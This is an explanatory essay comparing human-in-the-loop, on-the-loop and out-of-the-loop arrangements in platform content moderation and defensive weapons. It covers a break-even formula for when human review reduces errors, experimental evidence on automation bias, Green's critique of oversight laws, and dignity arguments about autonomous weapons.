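# When to keep a human in the loop of automated decisions: content moderation and weapons law compared

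## What it means to have a human in the loop

Software now makes many decisions that people used to make, such as which posts a social network takes down, which benefit claims look fraudulent and which radar track is an incoming rocket. Lawmakers and officials who worry about such decisions often call for a "human in the loop". The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where it means a cycle of measuring, acting and measuring again. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, traces the phrase back to 1965, when M. J. Pedelty reviewed artificial intelligence for NASA and sorted control systems into those that contained a human and those that did not. Those two categories were enough for the machines of that time, but most writers now use three.

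### In, on and out of the loop

Two examples show the difference. In the first, a platform's classifier, a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, flags a post as a threat of violence. In the second, a military base has a gun that can shoot down rockets and drones, and its radar detects an incoming object.

With a **human in the loop**, a machine's decision takes effect only after a person acts or approves. A flagged post stays online in a review queue until a moderator presses "remove". A gun tracks an incoming rocket but does not fire until an operator authorises the shot.

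With a **human on the loop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The classifier takes posts down as it flags them, and a moderator who sees it making mistakes can reverse a removal or switch the rule off. The gun fires at whatever meets its criteria unless the operator stops it.

With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can intervene in the individual decision. The platform removes the post on upload, and no employee sees the case. The gun fires at anything that fits its settings, and nobody can stop it.

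The difference between a human "in" the loop and one "on" the loop matters when the person does nothing, whether from fatigue, overload or a dropped connection. A system with a human on the loop will still take down the post or fire the gun, whereas one with a human in the loop will leave the post up and let the incoming rocket land. Choosing between the two arrangements therefore partly means deciding whether to risk a wrongful action or a harmful failure to act.

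The three labels have been common in the weapons debate since Human Rights Watch used them to sort robotic weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012). The US military uses different terms. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, roughly match a human in the loop, and its "operator-supervised" weapons come closest to a human on the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition, which DefenseScoop quoted in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a human on the loop can still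 count as autonomous.

The same drone could have a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on its settings and the orders of the unit that flies it. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage.

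A harder problem is deciding which task the loop covers, because that determines whether a human is in it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) uses the elevator as an example. If the task is to move the car to a requested floor, no human has been in the loop since automatic elevators replaced operators, but if the task includes choosing the floor, the passenger is in the loop on every ride. DiNapoli makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop of driving and on the loop of keeping a distance. A platform could likewise describe its removals as human decisions because people wrote the rule and chose the classifier. The label therefore means little unless the decision it applies to is specified. In the two examples, that decision is whether to remove a particular post or fire at a particular rocket.

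### A place in the loop is not the same as influence

The phrase "in the loop" describes a person's position in a decision process, not whether the person can do anything useful there. The Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, is a real version of the gun in the example. According to DiNapoli, the system detects and tracks incoming rounds, an operator certifies the target, and the weapon then fires hundreds of 20-millimetre rounds. The operator has very little time. A former C-RAM operator described the job as pressing a button that authorises the weapon, and thought it close to the limit of what a human can react to. Some critics would say that this operator, though formally in the loop, is really out of it.

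Three terms help to describe such cases.

- A **decision-support system** is software that proposes or ranks targets or decisions and leaves the formal choice to a person. A queue of flagged posts, sorted by score, is one. So is a program that suggests targets to a commander.
- **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong.
- **Nominal review** is review in which a person formally approves a decision without the time, information or authority to change it.

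Automation bias and nominal review need different fixes. Unlike a nominal reviewer, a moderator with automation bias had the chance to catch the mistake but missed it.

Writers disagree on whether a nominal reviewer counts as a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch classed weapons with very limited supervision as "fully autonomous", together with weapons that have no supervisor. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision, effective or not, including people whom others would place on the loop. They chose this wide definition to show how often the law installs people who cannot do the job. DiNapoli would drop the term and ask for "meaningful human control" instead, but according to Just Security that phrase is as ambiguous as the ones it competes with. It seems best to separate the reviewer's position from the quality of the review, so that one can say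 the C-RAM operator is in the loop and still ask whether the review is nominal.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, offer a more exact way to describe how much a person contributes. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, a program that can pause, query an outside source, in this case a human, and continue with the answer. A query counts as "real" only if different answers leave different sets of final results possible, and halting the machine does not count as a result. In "trivial monitoring", the machine makes no real queries and the human can only let it proceed or stop it, as when a route planner offers a driver one route to accept or refuse. In an "endpoint action", the machine makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output, as when the planner offers several routes. In "involved interaction", the machine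 makes more than one real query, as when the driver works through the trip with the planner.

By this test, a moderator who can only confirm or cancel a removal is a trivial monitor, even though the post stays up until the moderator acts. So is an operator who can only authorise or withhold fire. The word "trivial" understates both roles, because leaving a post up affects the person who wrote it and holding fire affects the person targeted. Chiodo and colleagues themselves describe the power to stop the machine as a crucial safety role. Their scheme is more useful for showing that such a person cannot steer the machine towards a third option, such as a warning label on the post.

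### Four points at which a person can act

The in/on/out distinction covers only the moment of decision. People also shape automated decisions before and after that moment, and can do so at four points.

**Setting the rules and limits beforehand.** On a platform, staff write the rule against threats, choose the score above which the classifier removes a post without asking, and decide which languages or topics always go to a person. On the base, a commander decides when to switch the gun on, which sector it covers and what it may treat as a target. The US Department of Defense, in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. (The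 White House has since ordered a review of the directive.)

DiNapoli cites James Baker's point that a human always writes the code and chooses to deploy the machine. Some people argue from this that a human is always in the loop, but a standard that every machine meets cannot help anyone choose between two of them. It is more useful to scrutinize those early decisions themselves. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Crootof and colleagues use the case to show how readily investigators blame the nearest human and overlook the people who designed and bought the system.

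**Approving each decision** is the strict sense of having a human in the loop. Unlike someone who only sets limits, the person judges a particular post or target on the facts available at the time. The two roles can be hard to tell apart. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm hunts them down one by one, it is unclear whether the commander chose those targets or only set a limit within which the machines chose.

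A **human on the loop** monitors an automated system without reviewing every case, and intervenes when something seems wrong. This helps only if there is time to intervene between the first sign of trouble and the harm. A moderator who notices that a classifier is deleting news reports about a bombing can switch it off after the first few hundred, before it deletes the rest. An operator who notices that an automated gun has locked on to a friendly helicopter may have only a moment to stop it from firing.

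A human can review an automated decision after it takes effect. In content moderation, a moderator may restore a post when a user appeals, or an auditor may sample last month's removals and find that a rule wrongly removes posts containing slang. Even if no human was involved in a removal, a person can still reverse it. After an automated weapon fires, investigators can establish what went wrong and change the settings for next time, but they cannot undo the shot.

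A platform may combine these points by setting a threshold beforehand, letting the classifier act alone above it, sending doubtful posts to moderators and hearing appeals from everyone.

### What the person is there to do

If designers are told to include a human but not why, they have to guess the human's purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles for a human in the loop and stress that one person often fills several at once. Five of these roles matter most for content moderation and weapons.

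- *Correcting errors.* The person catches decisions that are factually wrong, that are right in general but wrong in the circumstances, or that reflect a bias in the data. In Michigan a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment fraud without any human involvement, and a later audit found that 93 per cent of its findings were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44 per cent were still wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure what the reviewers added.
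- *Justifying the decision.* The person gives reasons that the affected party can understand and contest.
- *Bearing responsibility.* Someone is there to answer for the outcome, legally or morally.
- *Respecting the person affected.* On this view it is degrading to have a machine alone decide something important about you. The claim is about dignity, and it would hold even if the machine were never wrong.
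- *Slowing the process.* Friction is sometimes the point. A regulator could require human approval of each trade in order to blunt high-frequency trading.

The other four roles are resilience (taking over when the system breaks down), standing in (being visible proof that somebody did something), keeping a human in a job, and acting as an interface between the system and its users.

A person well placed for one of these purposes may be useless for another, because each requires different powers. As Crootof and colleagues point out, a person who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. Someone who is there to justify a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it, but doesn't need the power to change it. For example, an appeals agent who can see which rule a post broke and explain it to the user, but cannot restore the post, may justify the removal well but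 can never correct it. A moderator who clears a queue quickly and accurately but records no reasons may correct errors without justifying the decisions.

The mismatch does most harm when responsibility is assigned. A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision if they had the power, information, judgement and time to make it, but someone who had none of these can still be blamed. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and the system is protected from it. US road-safety regulators found sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had handed back control less than one second before impact. A driver can't correct anything in that time, but can still be blamed. An air-defence operator with a few seconds and one button is in much the same position.

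Whether a human adds useful friction or protects dignity also depends on the setting. A pause before a platform deletes an account may be a benefit in itself, while a pause before a defensive gun fires can lead to the deaths of the people it protects. Dignity is a concern when the target is an aircraft with a crew, but Crootof and colleagues observe that an incoming missile has no claim to a human decision about its fate.

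One purpose for keeping a human in the loop can also conceal another. Professionals who want to keep their jobs have good reason to say that the machine needs them to catch its errors, and often it does. But if the aim is to correct errors, a better machine might do that more cheaply, and people are unlikely to consider that option unless they separate correcting errors from protecting jobs.

### Five features that separate the two fields

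Crootof and colleagues tell regulators to consider context, including the kind of harm and how much speed matters. For decisions about posts and rockets, five features of the context matter most.

| Feature | Removing a post | Shooting down a rocket or drone |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | Very large and continuous | Small, but an attack can bunch many into one moment |
| Time available | Usually hours or days; less for a post that spreads fast | Seconds |
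| Reversibility | The platform can restore the post, though not the audience it missed | None once the rounds hit |
| Severity of error | Mostly lost speech or income, or exposure to abuse; grave if a real threat stays up | Deaths on the base after a miss, or in a friendly aircraft after a wrong shot |
| Can the affected person complain? | Yes, if the platform tells them and hears appeals | Not if they are dead; survivors and families can seek an inquiry |

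Human review can fail because there are too many decisions or because each one must be made too quickly, and hiring more people solves only the first problem. If *n* decisions arrive each hour and a person needs *t* minutes for each, the work takes *nt*/60 people working without breaks. A platform that flagged 6,000 posts an hour and gave each one a minute would need 100 moderators. At ten seconds a post it would need about 17, but their judgement would be less reliable. Adding operators to a gun that shoots down incoming rockets would not give them any more seconds before impact. The Department of Defense makes an exception for both problems. Operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks" can skip a senior review that most other autonomous weapons must pass, provided that the targets they select and engage are objects,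 such as incoming rockets, and not people.

A later review can achieve more when the decision can be reversed, and it can find mistakes more easily when people complain. A user who appeals points the platform to a decision that may be wrong, so the platform doesn't have to search for it. Appeals are better at revealing posts wrongly removed than posts wrongly left up, since people whose posts vanish have more reason to complain than people who never learn that a threat against them stayed online. In air defence there are hardly any such complaints, so the people who run the system have to look for its mistakes themselves.

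These features vary from decision to decision within each field, however, and some content moderation decisions resemble typical weapons decisions, and vice versa. When someone broadcasts a shooting live, the platform has minutes at most to act, and copies may stay online even after it removes the video. An air strike on a building can take days to plan, which gives lawyers and analysts time to check the target. If a decision-support system proposed that target, the commander who approves it has far more time than the C-RAM operator, but may still approve it without examining it.

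## Whether a reviewer will reduce errors

A reviewer can correct the machine's wrong decisions but can also overturn its correct ones, so whether review reduces errors depends on two rates. The **catch rate** is the share of the machine's wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects, and it is what people who argue for human review usually have in mind. The **false reversal rate** is the share of the machine's correct decisions that a reviewer overturns. A machine that is good enough to use gets most decisions right, so even a low false reversal rate can produce many new errors.

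### The break-even calculation

Suppose a reviewer checks every decision that a machine makes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on seven quantities:

- *e*, the machine's error rate
- *d*, the reviewer's catch rate
- *s*, the reviewer's false reversal rate
- *L*₁, the cost of a machine error
- *L*₂, the cost of a new error that the reviewer makes
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one decision
- *w*, the cost of delaying one decision while it waits for review

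On an average decision, the reviewer's corrections save *e·d·L*₁, which is the chance that the machine is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times what the error would have cost. The reviewer's own mistakes cost (1 − *e*)·*s·L*₂. Review pays when the savings exceed all the costs:

*e·d·L*₁ > (1 − *e*)·*s·L*₂ + *c* + *w*

If the two kinds of error cost the same, and review is free and immediate, this simplifies to *e·d* > (1 − *e*)·*s*, or

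*e* > *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Suppose a platform's classifier makes 1,000,000 decisions about posts and gets 4 per cent of them wrong. Moderators check every decision, catching 70 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturning 3 per cent of the correct decisions. They correct 28,000 of the 40,000 wrong decisions but overturn 28,800 of the 960,000 correct ones, so the platform ends up with 40,800 errors instead of 40,000. The break-even error rate for these moderators is 0.03/0.73, or about 4.1 per cent, so they would reduce errors only if the classifier were wrong more often than that.

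The platform would gain more from reducing false reversals than from catching more machine errors. Catching every machine error would correct another 12,000 decisions, while cutting the moderators' false reversal rate from 3 to 1 per cent would avoid 19,200 new errors. With the lower rate, review would remove a net 18,400 errors, or one for every 54 posts reviewed. At 20 cents a review, each error removed would cost about $11, so review would be worthwhile only if an error costs more than that.

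A more accurate classifier also makes review harder to justify. If an upgrade cuts the classifier's error rate to 1 per cent, the original moderators, working as accurately as before, will correct 7,000 decisions and wrongly reverse 29,700 correct ones, a net increase of 22,700 errors. Review would reduce errors only if the moderators' false reversal rate were below about 0.7 per cent.

### When one error costs more than the other

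These results change greatly if one kind of error is more harmful than the other. The table uses the same million decisions and the same moderators, and leaves out the expense of review and the harm caused by delay.

| Relative cost of errors | Value of corrections | Cost of new errors | Review pays if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cost 1 | 28,000 | 28,800 | 4.1% |
| Machine error costs 10, reviewer's error costs 1 | 280,000 | 28,800 | 0.4% |
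| Machine error costs 1, reviewer's error costs 10 | 28,000 | 288,000 | 30% |

Which row applies depends on the decisions under review. If moderators check only removals, the classifier errs by taking down a harmless post, and a moderator errs by restoring a harmful one. The wrongful removal may be worse under a rule against spam, but restoring a real threat may be far worse under a rule against threats of violence. In that second case, a platform might sensibly let removals stand without review unless the classifier makes many mistakes.

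The gun that shoots down rockets might fire at a friendly aircraft, and its reviewer might mistakenly hold fire on a real rocket. Either error can kill, so the military has to estimate how many people each would put at risk. It also has to account for the delay. For most posts, *w* is close to zero, but if a rocket lands while the operator is still checking, *w* can outweigh everything else in the formula.

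The formula counts all machine errors as equally serious, so a reviewer who catches trivial mistakes and misses grave ones will score too well. It also works only if someone can tell which decisions were right, which is easier when identifying an aircraft than when judging whether a joke is a threat.

### What happens when people can overrule a machine

The most direct test is to let some people change a machine's output, forbid others to, and compare the results. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, did this with 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich. Participants predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test, using nine facts about each student. They chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed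 by more than two percentiles, and told participants that both were equally accurate on average. 108 people then had to submit the estimate unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

People who had to accept the algorithm's estimates unchanged chose to use it 66 per cent of the time, and the option to adjust the estimates raised that share by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments made the predictions slightly worse. The average error was 18.0 percentiles with a human in the loop and 17.4 without one (p = 0.04).

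A loss of 0.6 percentiles is small. The pattern of the adjustments is more worrying, because a person who is there to catch serious mistakes should change the worst estimates more often and by more than the others. These participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates overall, but they changed 64 per cent of those with smaller errors and only 60 per cent of the worst ones, which were off by at least 26 percentiles. When they did change one of the worst estimates, they also moved it less.

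A likely reason is that the participants had the same nine facts as the model. When a student does far better than the profile suggests, a reviewer can't tell this from the profile, so the model's worst errors look like reasonable estimates. The experiment is therefore good evidence about reviewers who see the same data as the machine, but weak evidence about reviewers who have information the machine lacks. The participants also weren't experts, though Sele and Chugunova suspect that experts would have relied less on the estimates and so made worse predictions.

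### When people improve on the machine

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. On tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as moderators and weapon operators usually do, the shortfall was 0.27.

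Only one of these comparisons helps someone decide whether to add a reviewer to a working machine, because the combination has to outperform the machine alone. The figure of 0.64 shows that AI helps people, which is useful if the alternative is a person working unaided.

Whether a reviewer reduces errors depends mostly on whether people or the AI are better at the task. Where the AI alone outperformed people alone, combining them produced results 0.54 worse than the AI's. Where people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. This second result is the strongest experimental evidence that human reviewers can reduce errors. In more than 95 per cent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of them resemble systems with a human in the loop.

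One set of experiments in the review changed the task but kept the same interface, pool of participants and AI accuracy, which was 73 per cent. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's help, so the AI was more accurate without them. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with help, which was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone.

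These percentages give minimums for the catch rate and the false reversal rate. With the birds, the AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time and people reduced that by 17 points, so they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of its errors. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 points, so people must have wrongly changed at least 5.5 per cent of the AI's correct answers, and more if they also fixed any wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust the machine or themselves.

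### Whether this still holds for current models

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since studied generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the numbers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of people and generative AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better performer by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. Still, they reached the same broad result as in 2024 from an almost entirely different set of studies.

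The older warning about average losses therefore still stands, and may even be too mild. Peer review takes time, so many of these experiments probably used weaker models than those in use in late 2026. As models improve, machines will do better alone on more tasks, and reviewers did harm on tasks of that kind in the earlier data.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report illegal content. In an experiment described in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 people to report illegal posts on a mock social-media feed. Each person saw twelve posts, two of them illegal under German criminal law, and had to choose the legal provision that a post had broken. One group had no help. Another saw an AI assistant's single suggestion with a short reason for it. A third saw arguments for and against several provisions,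 with no recommendation. For everyone who had help, the researchers made the assistant right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

When the assistant was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision more often than people who saw a single suggestion. Their mistakes were also legally closer to the right answer, at least when the assistant's error was plausible. The single suggestion made people faster when it was correct, but it didn't improve the reasons they wrote for their reports, which were sometimes worse than those written without help. The participants acted as users filing a report, so the experiment didn't measure how often professional moderators with a queue to clear would catch errors. The results do suggest that moderators can catch fewer errors when a platform shows them one confident answer.

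### What changes the two rates

Reviewers' catch rates and false reversal rates depend on the work they are given and the conditions they do it in.

Independent information may matter most. If a moderator can read the whole conversation but the classifier scored only one message, the moderator can discover that a "threat" is a song lyric. Similarly, an operator with a second sensor can check an identification against something other than the machine's own display. Such information can raise the catch rate while lowering the false reversal rate, whereas telling reviewers to be more suspicious is likely to raise both.

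**Skill and training** help people resist bad advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Overall, they did so 23 per cent of the time.

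People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to switch their answer on an AI's advice. Their predicted chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who had failed every practice round switched more than 25 per cent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Switching is only an indirect measure of automation bias, since people who follow correct advice also switch.

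*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a follow-up study, examined good and bad AI advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using the same task. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had a predicted 8.3 per cent chance of following it, against 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, sex, age and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think military training explains much of the gap, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its cadets, the cadets in the study were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after everyone else.

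The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure appears to include people who agreed with the advice from the start. With five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, the cadets would have had about 524 trials. The analysis counted 516, so it seems to include nearly every such round, even those in which the participant's first answer was already right. A proper estimate of the false reversal rate would use only the rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. False reversals are still a real danger. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

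**Rare errors** are harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera concluded in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving a system therefore leaves reviewers with fewer errors to find, and they may also catch a smaller share of them. If the invented platform cut its error rate to 1 per cent and its moderators' catch rate fell to 50 per cent as a result, review would add more errors than it removed once moderators overturned more than about one correct decision in 200.

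**Time and workload** affect how much reviewers rely on the machine. Horowitz and Kahn consider it well established that people lean more on automation when they are short of time or the task is difficult. In their own data, people with AI advice were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch in the harder rounds, which gave them less time or hid more of the aircraft. A moderator who has to clear a post every ten seconds works under similar pressure, but for hours.

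**Explanations** are the condition for which the evidence has changed most. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding an explanation to the AI's answer made no significant difference. Their analysis of generative AI found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That is encouraging, but it does not show that explanations help reviewers outperform the AI alone, and the experiments that offered explanations may have differed in other ways. The reporting experiment suggests that the form of the explanation matters. A reason for only one answer can make that answer more convincing even when it is wrong, whereas reasons for several answers leave the reviewer to choose between them.

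**Seeing the machine's answer first** can also distort a reviewer's judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in simulated cases with support from what they believed was an AI system, and incorrect support affected their judgements. Requiring reviewers to record a preliminary decision before they see the machine's can improve the result, according to research cited in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). But this takes longer, which raises the cost of review, and it is hardly possible for an operator with seconds to act.

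### Green's case against assuming that oversight works

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions without any human involvement, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches are flawed because they rely on people to oversee algorithms, and most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.

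Some of that evidence comes from real decisions. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a trial, but Green finds they usually do so in harmful ways. They detain people the tool recommends for release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

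The evidence on judges is harder to interpret than the evidence on facial recognition, where a match is either the right person or not. A judge who detains someone against the tool's advice may be weighing things that the tool ignores, or may think that a crime by a released defendant is much worse than an unnecessary detention, which would mean different values for *L*₁ and *L*₂ in the formula. That would not excuse harsher treatment of Black defendants with identical scores.

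Green also notes that reviewers sometimes do correct an algorithm's errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm scores reports of child abuse and neglect, and staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But Green argues more generally that agencies tend to adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. If that is right, governments will often use human oversight in the same situation where Vaccaro and colleagues found that people made things worse.

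A second objection is that oversight rules make bad algorithms look acceptable. The police chief of Detroit admitted that his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. When it led to the arrest of an innocent man, he blamed a sloppy investigation. The break-even formula would strongly support human review of such a system. Reviewers with the catch rate and false reversal rate from the invented example would correct 672,000 of every million matches and wrongly reverse only 1,200 correct ones, but they would leave 288,000 wrong matches in place. The formula compares a reviewed machine with an unreviewed one and leaves out the option of not using the machine. Green would have agencies consider that option first, and improve or stop using any algorithm that officials trust only when people frequently override it.

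Green proposes instead that the agency bear the burden of proof, in two stages. First, the agency writes a report to justify using the algorithm. The report must consider whether the use violates basic rights, how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how well the algorithm performs. If the agency wants a person to oversee the algorithm, it must also provide evidence that the person can do it. Green suggests laboratory tests with ordinary people, then with the officials who would do the job, and monitoring after launch. In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has approved it.

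This proposal is attractive because it would require someone to estimate the catch rate and the false reversal rate before relying on them. The main practical difficulty is that laboratory estimates may be too optimistic. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a real system might be wrong once in a hundred decisions, and people tend to miss rare errors. An agency would need to test its reviewers at a realistic error rate, which takes many more cases. Measuring the two rates in a live system is also difficult. Public approval is easier to arrange for a welfare algorithm than for targeting software whose performance a military wants to keep secret.

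### Whether reviewers can keep up

Even a good reviewer may be too slow for the volume of decisions. Sekwenz and colleagues describe online platforms as too large and complex for human moderation alone. A staffing calculation supports this view, since at one minute each, a million decisions a day would take around 2,800 moderators, each reviewing posts for six hours.

The usual answer is to have people review only some cases. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a division of labour in which language models deal quickly with easy cases and supply reasons to human experts on cases that depend on cultural context or unclear intent. This fits the evidence on where people help, provided they are better than the machine at the hard cases. In their analysis of generative AI, Vaccaro and colleagues also found that human-AI combinations did better when people and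 AI handled different parts of a task. The weakness is that a person may never see a case that the machine gets wrong with high confidence.

Reviewing everything can also add errors, which is a better reason to avoid it than staffing. In the invented example, even a platform with unlimited money and moderators would have ended up with more errors than it started with, because nearly all of the decisions under review were already correct. The platform does better if it sends people only the posts on which the machine is most likely to be wrong. The objection from scale therefore applies to universal review, which was often a poor idea anyway, but not to selective review.

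This argument has more force against organisations that keep the reviewer and speed up everything else. The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to help find and identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an Army corps with Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information for decisions in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. This doesn't show that anybody approved a strike without checking it. But if proposals multiply while fewer people check them, each proposal gets less attention, and at some point the review becomes nominal.

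A commander who uses software to propose targets for planned strikes can limit each day's attacks to the number of targets the staff have time to examine. A platform cannot control how many posts its users write, and a base under rocket fire cannot control how many rockets arrive.

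## When a human is owed even if errors do not fall

Under the break-even formula, a reviewer is worth having only if review makes errors fewer or less harmful. Many people would want a human involved even if an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers, or a classifier made fewer than moderators. Some would still object to a machine deciding alone to kill or silence a person. They usually appeal to dignity, the need for someone to take responsibility, or the right to a hearing. These reasons call for quite different kinds of human involvement.

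### Dignity and the decision to kill

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, made the dignity argument in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council as its special rapporteur on unlawful killings. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) later split the debate into two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether autonomous weapons can choose targets at least as lawfully as people do, and even if they can, the second, "Should they do it?", remains open.

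Heyns's answer to the second question is no, at least for weapons that leave people without meaningful control. The argument has two premises:

1. A decision to kill someone is acceptable only if whoever makes it can recognise the target as a human being and weigh what the death means.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it only matches sensor data to a description of a target.

According to the dignity argument, a machine that decides to kill treats a person as a thing to be destroyed, even if the target is lawful and nobody else is hurt. The argument covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so more accurate targeting does not answer it. However, "dignity" is hard to define, and Sharkey (2018) discusses differing accounts of what it means in this debate.

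A critic can reply that victims gain nothing from having a human killer. Soldiers already kill people they never see by firing shells at map coordinates, and it is hard to say how this shows the dead more respect than a computer would. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, oppose fully autonomous weapons but concede part of this point. If programmers build a weapon that attacks only lawful targets, they write, it is unclear how a soldier's decision differs morally from that of the people who programmed and deployed the weapon.

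The roboticist Ronald Arkin goes further and argues that machines could spare people whom soldiers would kill, because robots don't panic, hate or seek revenge. He has proposed an "ethical governor", software in the weapon that would keep its attacks within the law. Heyns gives the example of a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter or a civilian and may shoot out of fear. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fires first.

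If Arkin is right, keeping humans in charge could lead to more deaths. Suppose that in some campaign soldiers would wrongly kill twenty civilians and machines would kill five. Anyone who insists on soldiers for the sake of dignity has to justify the deaths of fifteen more people, who also had dignity.

Heyns accepts much of this. He calls human compliance with the law of armed conflict appallingly low, and thinks commanders may have a duty to use technology that improves targeting. In 2017 he doubted that machines could reliably tell a fighter from a hunter with a gun, or weigh civilian deaths against a military advantage that keeps changing, but better technology may remove those doubts. His objection in principle is that soldiers, though capable of atrocities, can also behave better than the law requires, while a machine built to meet the legal minimum cannot.

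Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar whom Shany and Shereshevsky cite, replies that anyone who counts soldiers' compassion must also count their cruelty, including every case in which a soldier kills a civilian on purpose. This is a serious problem for Heyns. If compassion matters because of the lives it saves, the dispute is again about whether soldiers or machines would cause fewer deaths overall, and machines might.

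### The freedom not to shoot

To avoid that contest, Shany and Shereshevsky assume that autonomous weapons might obey the law better than soldiers. They object to them anyway, because such weapons remove the choice not to fire. Their main example comes from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench in full view, and Orwell did not shoot, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands.

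The law of war allowed Orwell to shoot but did not require it. Shany and Shereshevsky see this freedom as one of the restraints on war, whether a soldier holds fire out of pity, principle or whim. As they describe it, an autonomous weapon attacks whatever meets its criteria and could use all the force the law permits against every lawful target. Its targets also lose the hope that a person might decide to spare them.

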